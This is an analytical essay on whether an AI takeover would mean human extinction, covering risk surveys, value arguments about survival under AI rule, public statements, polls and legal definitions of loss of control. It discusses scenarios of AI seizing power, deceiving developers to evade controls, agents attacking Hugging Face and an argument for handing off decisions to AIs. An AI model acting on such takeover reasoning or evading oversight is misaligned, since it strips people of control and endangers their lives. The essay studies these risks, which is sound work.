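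AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. The 2023 round still seems to be the latest with published figures, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used it for comparison in March 2026. For that study, the audience of an event at Harvard University answered a slightly altered version of the first question. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, roughly ten times the AI researchers' median. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, so they were hardly typical, and AI had also advanced a great deal since the 2023 round.

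In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk answered a similar combined question about the years up to 2100. Their median estimate was 25%. Several added comments that distinguished extinction from disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future shaped by human values as disempowerment, even if no humans of today's kind were left.

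AI researchers seem much less worried about extinction when asked an open question. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's article on the survey is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The two surveys could both be right, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. AI Impacts also points out that only 4% of those contacted answered the London survey.

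### Forecasts of deaths alone

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament separated extinction from disempowerment. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median among superforecasters was 0.38%. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records of predicting events.

The experts' 3% and the 5% in the AI Impacts survey come from different people who were asked about different deadlines, so the 2-point difference between them doesn't measure the chance of disempowerment without extinction. The tournament's participants also disagreed widely. Leaving out the seven who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%.

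Participants also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median was 12% among the experts and about 2% among the superforecasters. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe is crude, but it suggests that experts expected about one in four such catastrophes to end in extinction, and superforecasters about one in six. These ratios don't give the chance of extinction after a takeover, because a takeover might kill nobody and a catastrophe might happen without a takeover.

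The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in May and June 2026, again about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people within five years. The answers, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), depended heavily on how quickly AI advances by 2030. The table gives the median expert's probability of such a catastrophe directly caused by AI.

| Deadline | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
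|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A catastrophe that killed 900 million people would qualify, though it would be far from extinction. A permanent takeover that killed a few thousand would not, so someone who was sure AI would seize power peacefully could answer zero. Forecasters gave lower estimates if they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a catastrophe this large.

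Public polls have come closer to treating loss of control and extinction separately. In October 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about both for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought the same about AI destroying humanity. If everyone in the second group was also in the first, about five in six of those who thought a loss of control at least somewhat likely also thought so of destruction. The overlap may be smaller, and respondents could have understood "destroy humanity" in different ways. Still, the public seems to distinguish between the two outcomes much less than Greenblatt does.

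### How far to trust the numbers

Small changes in a question can greatly change the answer. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events gave much lower estimates, and answers to different versions of the question differed by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but their answers also depend on wording. In the 2023 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116.

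Another method is to estimate the odds of an outcome from how often similar events led to it in the past. Freitas-Groff (2023) did this for extinction and takeover by superhuman AI in *AI Reference Classes*. He found that AI's expected degree of control over the world far exceeded the odds of extinction. He called the work rough and admitted to playing "a bit fast and loose" with his model. The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of comparisons, because the fate of species that lost out to humans suggests much higher odds than the fate of countries that lost wars.

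AI Impacts gives two modest reasons for collecting such guesses. First, the survey shows that some people who work in AI are worried about an existential threat, which people used to deny. Second, any government that decides to speed up or slow down AI has to guess how dangerous it is, and the guesses of thousands of researchers may be better than the unstated assumptions of a few officials.

None of these surveys or tournaments asked people how likely it is that everyone would die if AI seized power, so the only direct estimates come from a handful of people who mostly know one another's arguments. Christiano and Greenblatt both expect about half of humanity to die, but their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because both rely on the argument that an AI could spare people while giving up almost nothing. If that argument is wrong, both estimates are too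 low.

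## Whether survival under AI rule is better than extinction

Greenblatt estimates that humanity would survive three AI takeovers in four, but people can disagree about how much that survival is worth. Most people alive at the time would presumably much prefer life in a reserve or under a kind guardian to death. Someone who thinks mainly about the next billion years might consider survival under AI rule almost as bad as extinction, because AIs would control nearly everything within reach in both cases.

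### If the long-term future matters most

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares allows that humanity might get a small future on an asteroid turned into a computer, in an alien zoo, or even around a star of its own. He hasn't tried to work out which is most likely, because he thinks it "doesn't much matter" compared with who gets the rest of the universe.

A simple scale shows why he thinks so. Suppose extinction scores 0, human control of all 20 billion reachable galaxies scores 100, and value rises in proportion to resources. If an AI took over but left people the whole Milky Way, that outcome would score five billionths of a point. Preventing the takeover would therefore be worth nearly 100 points more than surviving it.

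The result depends heavily on the assumption that value is proportional to resources. Someone might instead think that every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value. It takes about 11 such increases to go from one star to the 100 billion or more in the Milky Way, and about ten more to go from there to 20 billion galaxies, so people left with one galaxy would have about half the value they could have had. The long view therefore makes survival trivial only for people who think that a second galaxy full of happy people is as valuable as the first.

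One commenter on Soares's essay suggested that if acausal trade works well enough, the universe might end up much the same whether humans or AIs were in charge, since each would honour the other's wishes. The main thing at stake would then be what happened to living people during the takeover.

### If the people alive now matter most

If only the deaths of people alive now matter, a takeover that kills half of humanity is better than one that kills everyone, because four billion fewer people die. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett (2024) gives the deaths of people alive now as the main reason extinction by AI would be bad. But he adds that extinction would not be far worse than what people already face, since without a radical advance in medicine, ageing will kill nearly everyone alive today within several decades.

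Delaying superintelligence can also be harmful. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if we consider only people who already exist. A simpler calculation than his, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose people can expect 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,000 with it, unless it kills them immediately. Launching it then gives them more years on average as long as the chance of death is below 96%.

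Few economists would go that far. Barnett cites a model by the economist Chad Jones in which the acceptable risk of extinction depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If each doubling of consumption is worth the same to them, a 1-in-3 chance of extinction can be worth taking. If the value falls faster, people should be much more cautious, because even unlimited consumption would make them only a little better off. Large risks become acceptable again if AI also lengthens lives, since a longer life makes up for a risk of death much better than extra consumption does.

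Because it is an average, the 96% calculation treats a gamble with everyone's life the same as a plan to kill 96% of people for certain so that the other 4% can live for 1,000 years, which hardly anyone would approve. It also leaves out what people want for their grandchildren, or for the world after their deaths.

If only the length and comfort of present lives count, then, oddly, an AI that seized power, killed nobody and cured ageing would have left most people better off.

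### Saying that everyone will die

The commenter who told Soares that most people care more about their families than about distant galaxies also questioned his honesty. Yudkowsky had been saying on podcasts that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and many people took Soares to mean the same. That warning can frighten people who wouldn't care about losing the galaxies. The commenter argued that if the warning was false, it was deceptive, just as it would be deceptive for climate activists to say that missing the next emissions target would soon kill every human. The commenter wanted to know whether Soares had checked this convenient claim as carefully as he would have checked an inconvenient one.

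Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. Every plausible way he saw for humanity to continue involved something he would call death. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be stuck in the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought this outcome unlikely. He also saw no need to mention exotic rescues, such as aliens restoring the dead, just as people who believe in an afterlife warn their friends about lethal dangers without adding a caveat about heaven.

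The comparison with heaven is a good response to the idea that aliens might revive the dead, but not to the possibility Christiano had raised, that an AI might never kill people at all. Soares thought the odds of that were low, so he wasn't deceiving anyone by saying what he believed. However, he also confirmed that he hadn't thought much about whether an AI might spare people, which is a good reason not to sound certain.

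The wording confused at least one commenter, who had believed that literally everyone dies in more than 90% of the possible outcomes of misaligned AI. After learning from the discussion that many participants disagreed, the commenter no longer knew what people meant by "P(doom)". A warning that AI could take control permanently and might well kill everyone would avoid this confusion and still alarm people who care mostly about their families.

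### When survival could be worse than death

Redwood Research's essay notes that living people might suffer fates as bad as death or worse. Greenblatt's main example is extortion. Someone who wanted something from a civilisation that cares about humans could threaten to hurt humans an AI was holding, and might pay the AI to carry out the threat. An AI might also develop a warped interest in people during training and keep them in a condition that it liked and they hated. He thinks AIs are unlikely to have motives like these, partly because they would probably come to want something less specific after thinking about it.

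Survivors have an advantage over the dead because their situation can improve. A cruel AI might change its goals, or a rival might overthrow it. People who found their lives unbearable might also be able to choose to die, though not under guardians like Williamson's humanoids, who prevent people from harming themselves. AI rule would be worst if nobody could end it or escape it.

A small chance of a life of torture could outweigh a large chance of a decent life. Suppose death counts as 0, a decent life under AI rule as +1 and a life of torture as −100. Survival is then better than death on average only if the chance of torture is below about 1%. If a life of torture counts as −10 instead, the limit rises to about 9%. The risk of torture is a reason not to assume that any survival is good news, but it doesn't show that extinction is better, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk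 and people disagree about how bad the torture would be.

### Living at an AI's discretion

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, AIs might decide to keep them as pets. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, later said that people would *want* to be the family pet. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks they should not, even if the owner is kind. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, lays out Sparrow's argument roughly as follows:

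1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us.
4. Therefore, we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The argument relies on Pettit's view that a ruler can dominate people without ever using its power, as long as they have no reliable way to control it. A government interferes with its citizens, for example by taxing them, but they can remove it. People could not remove a superintelligence, even a friendly one that asked everyone's opinion before each decision and patiently explained itself. Pettit's test for this kind of inequality is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks people could not do so with a superintelligence, however well it treated them.

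Luck replies that the same argument would apply to God. A God who could intervene in human life at will would dominate everyone, and nobody could vote God out. Many people nevertheless hope that God exists. Luck concludes that they should want the most freedom that still allows somebody to step in for the right reasons. In one of his examples, humanity becomes decadent and sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. A superintelligence that dominated people could stop this, but one that could never act against human interests would have to let it happen. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents have to dominate their children to some extent to bring them up well.

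The comparison with God works less well for a machine. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God, whose goodness follows from knowing everything and being free from irrational influences. But the argument for extinction by indifference depends on the assumption that an AI could know nearly everything and still not care about people at all. Also, unlike children, who grow up, people under a superintelligence would stay under it. Luck isn't confident that even a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler. An AI that had seized power by defying its developers would be even less suitable.

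Sparrow compares life under a kind AI with life without superintelligence, not with extinction, which wouldn't make anybody free. Some people would say they would rather die than live under a master, as the American revolutionary Patrick Henry did in 1775, but Henry was choosing for himself. Somebody who preferred extinction to AI rule would be choosing for eight billion people, many of them children. Sparrow's argument is a strong reason not to count a comfortable life under AI rule as a success, but it isn't a reason to prefer extinction.

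### Human rulers and AI rulers

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AIs could become wiser and more virtuous than people and would also decide faster, which could matter if technology were changing very quickly. Human government is a low standard to beat, since nearly every past society oppressed some group or fought unnecessary wars, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious moral mistakes. The blogger would already prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough to do the job.

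Bentham's Bulldog answers the worry about disenfranchisement partly by arguing that, if minds can exist on computers, there could eventually be billions of them for every human. People might neglect their interests, as they have neglected those of animals, so taking the vote away from one human could benefit billions of other beings. Humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs governed everywhere else. But the argument holds only if digital minds can feel something and their AI rulers treat them better than humans would. If either assumption is wrong, people would have given up self-government without benefiting digital minds.

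These arguments support a handover much more than a takeover. Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence before a handover that the AIs aren't scheming and that they have done well on less important decisions, such as how to run a company. The blogger thinks giving a misaligned AI control of the world would be extremely bad. An AI could perhaps defy its developers because it had better values, but if it then seized power, nobody would have had the chance to check its values first.

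It is more useful to compare an AI ruler with a human dictator who has an obedient superintelligence than with the average person. The average person may be fairly decent but doesn't try to conquer the world, and those who do tend to be ruthless. Some tyrants have also enjoyed cruelty and revenge, which an AI might have no interest in. However, if an AI takes over, its training has failed in at least one important respect. Its other values might still be good, but people would have much less reason to trust them.

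A human ruler would probably be less likely than an AI to kill everyone, because most of what dictators want, such as admiration and obedience, has to come from other people. AI companions might weaken this protection if a dictator found them more satisfying than people. Death can also end a human dictator's rule, as it ended Stalin's, although better medicine might let a future dictator rule much longer. But a human takeover might be more likely than an AI takeover to involve deliberate cruelty.

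How badly humans might govern also matters over the long term. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future without a handover to AIs would probably follow no particular moral aim, and so would have less than a tenth of the value of one that AIs organised as a fair compromise between moral theories. The compromise future would itself have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future. If so, keeping humans in charge would still lose more than 99% of the future's potential value, and preventing a takeover would save much less than Soares assumes.

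### A civilisation of AIs

If an AI killed everyone, an AI civilisation would probably remain and might spread across the galaxies, whereas a giant asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation on Earth. Barnett argues that this difference matters greatly to anyone who wants the universe to contain as many happy beings as possible, whatever they are made of.

Barnett thinks the AIs could well be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved at least twice. An AI's goals might look pointless to people, but wanting a paperclip is not much stranger than wanting a luxury watch, and the AI might feel satisfaction when it gets one. Barnett also points out that few humans are trying to fill the universe with happy beings, and many would rather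 leave wild places as they are. He concludes that aligning AI with human preferences might make little difference to total happiness.

Christiano is less hopeful about what AIs would do if left to themselves. He thinks people imagine AIs as their children, making strange new art among the stars, when they could just as easily imagine an "automated PepsiCo" maximising its profits across the universe.

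A commenter on Barnett's essay objected that most value would come from people who deliberately set out to create good lives, not from consumption. If only 10% of people wanted to do this and the other 90% competed for status, the 90% might spend their money on the best land on Earth or the prettiest stars, leaving the 10% able to buy vast amounts of computing power cheaply. Barnett replied that AIs might include such altruists too, perhaps even more of them, since AIs would learn moral concepts from human writing.

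Neither of them can settle this without knowing what misaligned AIs would want. Even if Barnett is right, his argument mainly narrows the gap in value between human control and AI control. It does little to narrow the gap between AI rule and extinction, because an AI civilisation would exist in both cases, and under AI rule there would be people as well. An AI that spares people for their own sake may also be more likely to build a civilisation worth having, though this would not follow if it spared them only to sell them to aliens.

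Some people value the human species for its own sake, so for them a flourishing AI civilisation would not make up for human extinction. They would consider the survival of 10,000 people in a reserve vastly better than extinction. Barnett rejects this view as prejudice in favour of one species. He notes that it could justify delaying a cure for ageing by 100 years to reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point, even though billions of people would die because of the delay.

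### An example with invented numbers

These disagreements about value affect what people should do first. To use invented numbers, suppose that the chance of an AI takeover is 20%, that a takeover would kill half of the world's eight billion people on average, and that nothing else threatens them. One measure would cut the chance of takeover by one percentage point. Another would leave that chance unchanged but halve the deaths if a takeover happened.

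| | No measure | Takeover one point less likely | Half as many deaths in a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of takeover | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Average share of people killed in a takeover | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Expected deaths | 800 million | 760 million | 400 million |
| Chance that humans keep control of the future | 80% | 81% | 80% |

Making takeovers less deadly saves 400 million lives on average, while cutting the chance of a takeover by one percentage point saves 40 million, so someone who counts only deaths should strongly prefer the first. For this person, halving the deaths in a takeover is as good as halving the chance of one, however deadly takeovers are. Someone who cares only about control of the long-term future should prefer the one-point cut, because making takeovers less deadly doesn't affect who has control.

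Less extreme views fall in between. A person who cares about people alive now may think that life under AI rule is worth less than a free life. She should still choose to make takeovers less deadly unless she thinks life under AI rule is worth less than about 18% as much as a free life. If she thinks it is worse than death, making takeovers less deadly does harm.

The long view can also favour the second measure. Suppose this measure would also halve the chance that a takeover ends in extinction, from Greenblatt's 25% to 12.5%, and that extinction has zero value. It would then be the better choice if a future under AI rule were worth more than about 31% of one under human control. If value is proportional to resources and people keep one galaxy, a future under AI rule is worth far less than that. But if every tenfold increase in resources adds the same value, one galaxy is worth about half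 as much as all of them, and the second measure is better.

The example assumes that the two measures are equally difficult, which they may not be. Making an AI care slightly about people could save billions of lives, but Soares thinks it would be almost as hard as aligning the AI completely. Other ways to reduce deaths might be more practical. Greenblatt notes that if there were many rogue AIs, one might start a pandemic in a bid for power. Better defences against disease could save lives in such a pandemic, even if the defences didn't stop another AI from taking over later.

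### What people who disagree could still agree on

Greenblatt thinks the death toll should hardly affect what anyone does. Christiano lends this view some support, since he considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. In the example, cutting the chance of takeover by one percentage point saves 20 million lives on average if takeovers kill 25% of people and 72 million if they kill 90%, and either would be worth a great deal of effort. People who care about freedom have the same reason to prevent a takeover as people who care about galaxies. Even Bentham's Bulldog, who wants AIs to make most of the important decisions, doesn't want misaligned ones to seize power.

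The agreement isn't complete. Someone who thought an AI civilisation would be just as good as a human one, and who gave no special weight to people alive now, would have little reason to agree. Barnett, however, does care about people alive now, and he supports alignment work for their sake.

Delay is harder to agree on. Barnett thinks delaying advanced AI would probably do people alive now more harm than good if the chance of extinction or something similarly bad is below one in three, although a short pause that made AI much safer could still help them. Someone who wants above all to preserve the species would accept a long delay to remove a much smaller risk, so the two could fund the same alignment research but disagree about a ban.

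They might also disagree about whether to surrender. Suppose a takeover is under way and will kill a quarter of humanity if people give in. If they fight, half of humanity will die, but they will have a 5% chance of regaining control. Someone who wants to save as many living people as possible should give in, because fighting would kill two billion more people. Someone who takes the long view should fight, because a 5% chance at 20 billion galaxies is worth far more to them than certain survival in a small part of one.

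## How the two threats are used in public argument and policy

The best-known public warnings about AI focus on different outcomes. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Its signatories asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

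The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. The one-sentence statement leaves open how AI might kill everyone and what governments should do about it, which probably made it easier to sign. The press release mentions disempowerment only in a quotation from the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, who groups it with misinformation and malicious use as an immediate risk. The warning does not obviously cover a takeover in which people survive under permanent AI rule.

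The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) mentions both threats only in its introduction, in a list of concerns that runs from economic obsolescence and disempowerment to "potential human extinction". The statement itself calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names signatories as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The long list of dangers lets people sign for different reasons, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell mentioned only extinction when he defended the statement in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence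 Could Trigger Human Extinction*. He described it as a request for adequate safety measures on a technology that, according to its developers, could well cause human extinction.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, chose control. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that countries should unite behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails that he wants the G20 countries to agree on:

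- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement doesn't mention extinction. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister said he didn't want to create a sense that "all is doom". He quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned, with considerable uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

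The 2023 and 2026 statements leave out opposite cases. A warning about extinction covers a war in which an obedient AI designs a pathogen that kills everyone, but not an AI that rules a comfortable population forever. Burnham's principle of human control covers the AI ruler but not the pathogen, because humans control the AI that designs it, so he also needs the guardrail about bad actors.

### The resignation of September 2026

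On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that executives tone this down for the press but express the same fear in private. The headlines were mostly about death, but Coxon also warned about AI gaining power. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as predicting superhuman systems that could hack anything and "acquire real power and resources".

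Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that he also reassured readers that the company was trying its best, but conceded that it had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports this concession. Hubinger therefore gave a probability of extinction but explained it in terms of control.

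Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, expressed more confidence about loss of control than about mass death. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and in that case "most people could die". This fits his 2023 estimate that about half of AI takeovers would kill most people.

Most reports were less careful. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists well-known people's odds together and only afterwards describes "doom" as a catch-all for several kinds of catastrophe. In the list, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10–20% chance of human extinction, while Amodei gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many futures in which nobody dies.

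By 10 September Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, and several journalists had criticised it as too vague. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon named no project to shut down, no law to pass and no leader who should resign. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and predicted that this would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company. Forlini still thought Coxon had done some good, partly because he had given up his Anthropic shares and partly because he might encourage other researchers to speak.

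Forlini wanted to see emails or screenshots from moments when leaders realised that the technology was slipping beyond their control and ignored the signs. These would be evidence about control. Nobody can document human extinction before it happens, so anyone who asks for proof of an extinction warning will end up asking for evidence of something else. Some evidence about control was already public, because investigators had described in August how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Forlini thinks this incident helped Coxon's post spread by giving people a tangible example of AI going rogue.

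Other readers were angry with Anthropic rather than with Coxon. The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found Hubinger's reply more shocking than the resignation. His title turns a forecast into a threat, which is unfair to Hubinger, but people understandably heard it that way because Hubinger works for a company that is building the technology he thinks might kill them.

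In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Franzen (2026) argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's survival. He adds that if he is wrong, people could fight back with similarly powerful AIs on their side. He thinks it much more likely that people will use AI to oppress and kill one another.

Franzen's first point is about death and barely touches control. The "zookeeper" AI that Max Tegmark imagines also values humanity's continued existence, but it keeps people in an enclosure. The point is also weak as an argument about death, because a very intelligent AI could understand why people want to live without wanting them to live. Franzen's second point concerns control, and it would be a good one if the friendly AIs really were friendly and were at least as strong as the hostile one. His worry about human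 misuse is compatible with everything Coxon wrote, since a government could use AI to oppress people for ten years before losing control of it.

### How podcast guests argue about AI risk

The same mixture of threats also appears in longer discussions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests said about AI on nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's views into chains of reasoning, from premises to a conclusion, and then group the chains that relied on the same mechanism. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 sample chains without reservation.

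The researchers found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The table lists the arguments most directly relevant to control, survival and misuse.

| Argument | Side | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | Pessimistic | 14 | 12 |
| Self-improving AI escapes human control | Pessimistic | 10 | 10 |
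| AI becomes the successor species and leaves humans marginalised or obsolete | Pessimistic | 7 | 6 |
| AI is so much more intelligent that nobody can control it | Pessimistic | 6 | 4 |
| Autonomous AI ends human agency | Pessimistic | 2 | 2 |
| The danger is human misuse, since AI has no will of its own | Optimistic | 8 | 8 |

The elimination of humanity is the most common of these arguments, with 14 chains, but the two about uncontrollable AI have 16 between them. The categories overlap in meaning. The elimination argument ends in "extinction or catastrophic harm", so it doesn't always mean that everyone dies. Koçak and colleagues also use this argument, with the same 14 chains, as their main example of "loss of control". Most of the arguments about escaping control also end in some catastrophe. Only two speakers treated the loss of human agency as the existential threat in itself.

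The study also compared optimists with pessimists and traced about 40% of the underlying disagreements on existential risk to claims about cause and effect, 26% to forecasts, and only 11% to values. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

Values seldom divide people discussing extinction, which makes sense because hardly anyone favours it. Values would probably matter more if the question were whether to accept a comfortable life under AI rule. The counts can't show how common any view is outside the podcast, because one host chose the guests and some appeared several times.

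### What polls ask

Polls of the American public have the same problem with wording. The 2023 press release from the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of respondents believed that AI threatens humanity's future, which matches the figure in a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month. Franzen reports a more recent survey by Blue Rose Research, a firm aligned with the Democratic Party. YouGov's poll for Yahoo News is the only one of the three that asked separately about control and destruction.

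| Poll | Sample | What respondents believed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | 4,415 adults | AI threatens humanity's future | 61% |
| YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | AI is at least somewhat likely to become too advanced for humans to control | 63% |
| YouGov, October 2025 | The same adults | AI is at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Blue Rose Research, September 2026 | About 2,300 responses | Advanced AI is very or somewhat likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually | 64% |

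At least 10% of YouGov's respondents must have thought a loss of control was likely without thinking destruction was likely, so some of the public does separate the two threats.

The other polls can't show whether people distinguish takeover from extinction. Someone who expects humanity to live on under AI rule could still agree that AI threatens humanity's future. Blue Rose's question is closer to extinction, but a threat to survival is still weaker than destruction, since people may survive a threat. The difference between its 64% and YouGov's 53% therefore doesn't show that fear of extinction rose by 11 points in a year.

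Blue Rose's chart is dated 9 September, the day after Coxon's post. The Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal described it as a year's worth of changing attitudes in one week. Such a rapid shift might reverse. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, had accused Blue Rose in March of asking leading questions about AI.

Pollsters could tell much better whether the public thinks of takeover and extinction as one event by asking respondents what would happen to people if AI took control.

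### Loss of control in law

Lawmakers have mostly written about control, but they mean different things by it. The phrase "loss of control" already has many meanings in other fields. In aviation it can describe an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry it can describe someone mislaying radioactive material.

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". One kind is a loss of control over a model that causes "death or bodily injury", so the clause would not cover an AI that escaped and hurt nobody. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

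The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats loss of control as the risk that people will no longer be able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if no one is injured. Developers who follow the code have to assess and reduce this risk in advance. The code also covers temporary losses of control, while the International AI Safety Report's definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

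The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, defines loss of control the most broadly of the three. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control and other adverse incidents are. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quote the definition in full. It covers an AI that disobeys its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, works beyond its intended scope, pursues unintended goals, subverts attempts to shut it down, or "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". Any one of these is enough, so a literal reading would count a chatbot as out of control if it replied in English after its user asked for French.

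In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts the safety report's stricter definition because he is planning for catastrophes. He divides the cases in which people could still regain control into adversarial ones, where an AI deliberately undermines people, and accidental ones, which include gradual disempowerment.

The table shows how each definition would apply to three cases. The entries are interpretations, and a court or regulator might read the definitions differently.

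| Definition | An agent breaks out of a test and hurts nobody | AI takes permanent control without hurting anyone | People hand over decisions to obedient AI until they can't take them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's law, loss-of-control clause | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU code | Covered | Covered | Covered only if people can no longer direct the models or shut them down |
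| US bill | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered, since the AI does as it is told |
| Gruetzemacher | Not covered, if people regain control easily | Covered | Covered |

California's loss-of-control clause would not require anyone to report a completely peaceful AI takeover, even though such a takeover would be the largest loss of control in history. In practice, an AI would almost certainly hurt somebody or deceive its developer while taking over, so the law would probably apply at some point. But it would apply because of the injury or deception, and an official who counted only injuries would have little idea how much power the AI had taken.

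### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues want to give policymakers a clearer scale. They worry that without one, officials may raise the alarm over minor failures or overlook the early signs of serious ones. They placed 12 scenarios from earlier writing on a graph according to severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm. Since neither is easy to measure, they used economic impact to estimate both. They then divided loss of control into three degrees:

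- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. Its economic damage falls below the level at which the US government treats an event as a national one.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible. The example given is an event that makes humanity extinct.

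The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably count as a deviation. A rogue AI that shut down a country's hospitals for a month before engineers stopped it would be a bounded loss of control.

Permanent AI rule is much harder to classify. It isn't bounded, because people could not end it. It doesn't obviously count as strict either, because people would still be alive, which makes it less severe than extinction. The researchers exclude human disempowerment from the study, explaining in a footnote that its "uncertain nature" doesn't suit the method. They were trying to stay close to the existing evidence and avoid broad speculation, which is a sensible aim for a guide that officials might use. But human extinction is at least as speculative, and they still use it as their example for the top of the scale, apparently because it is easy to define.

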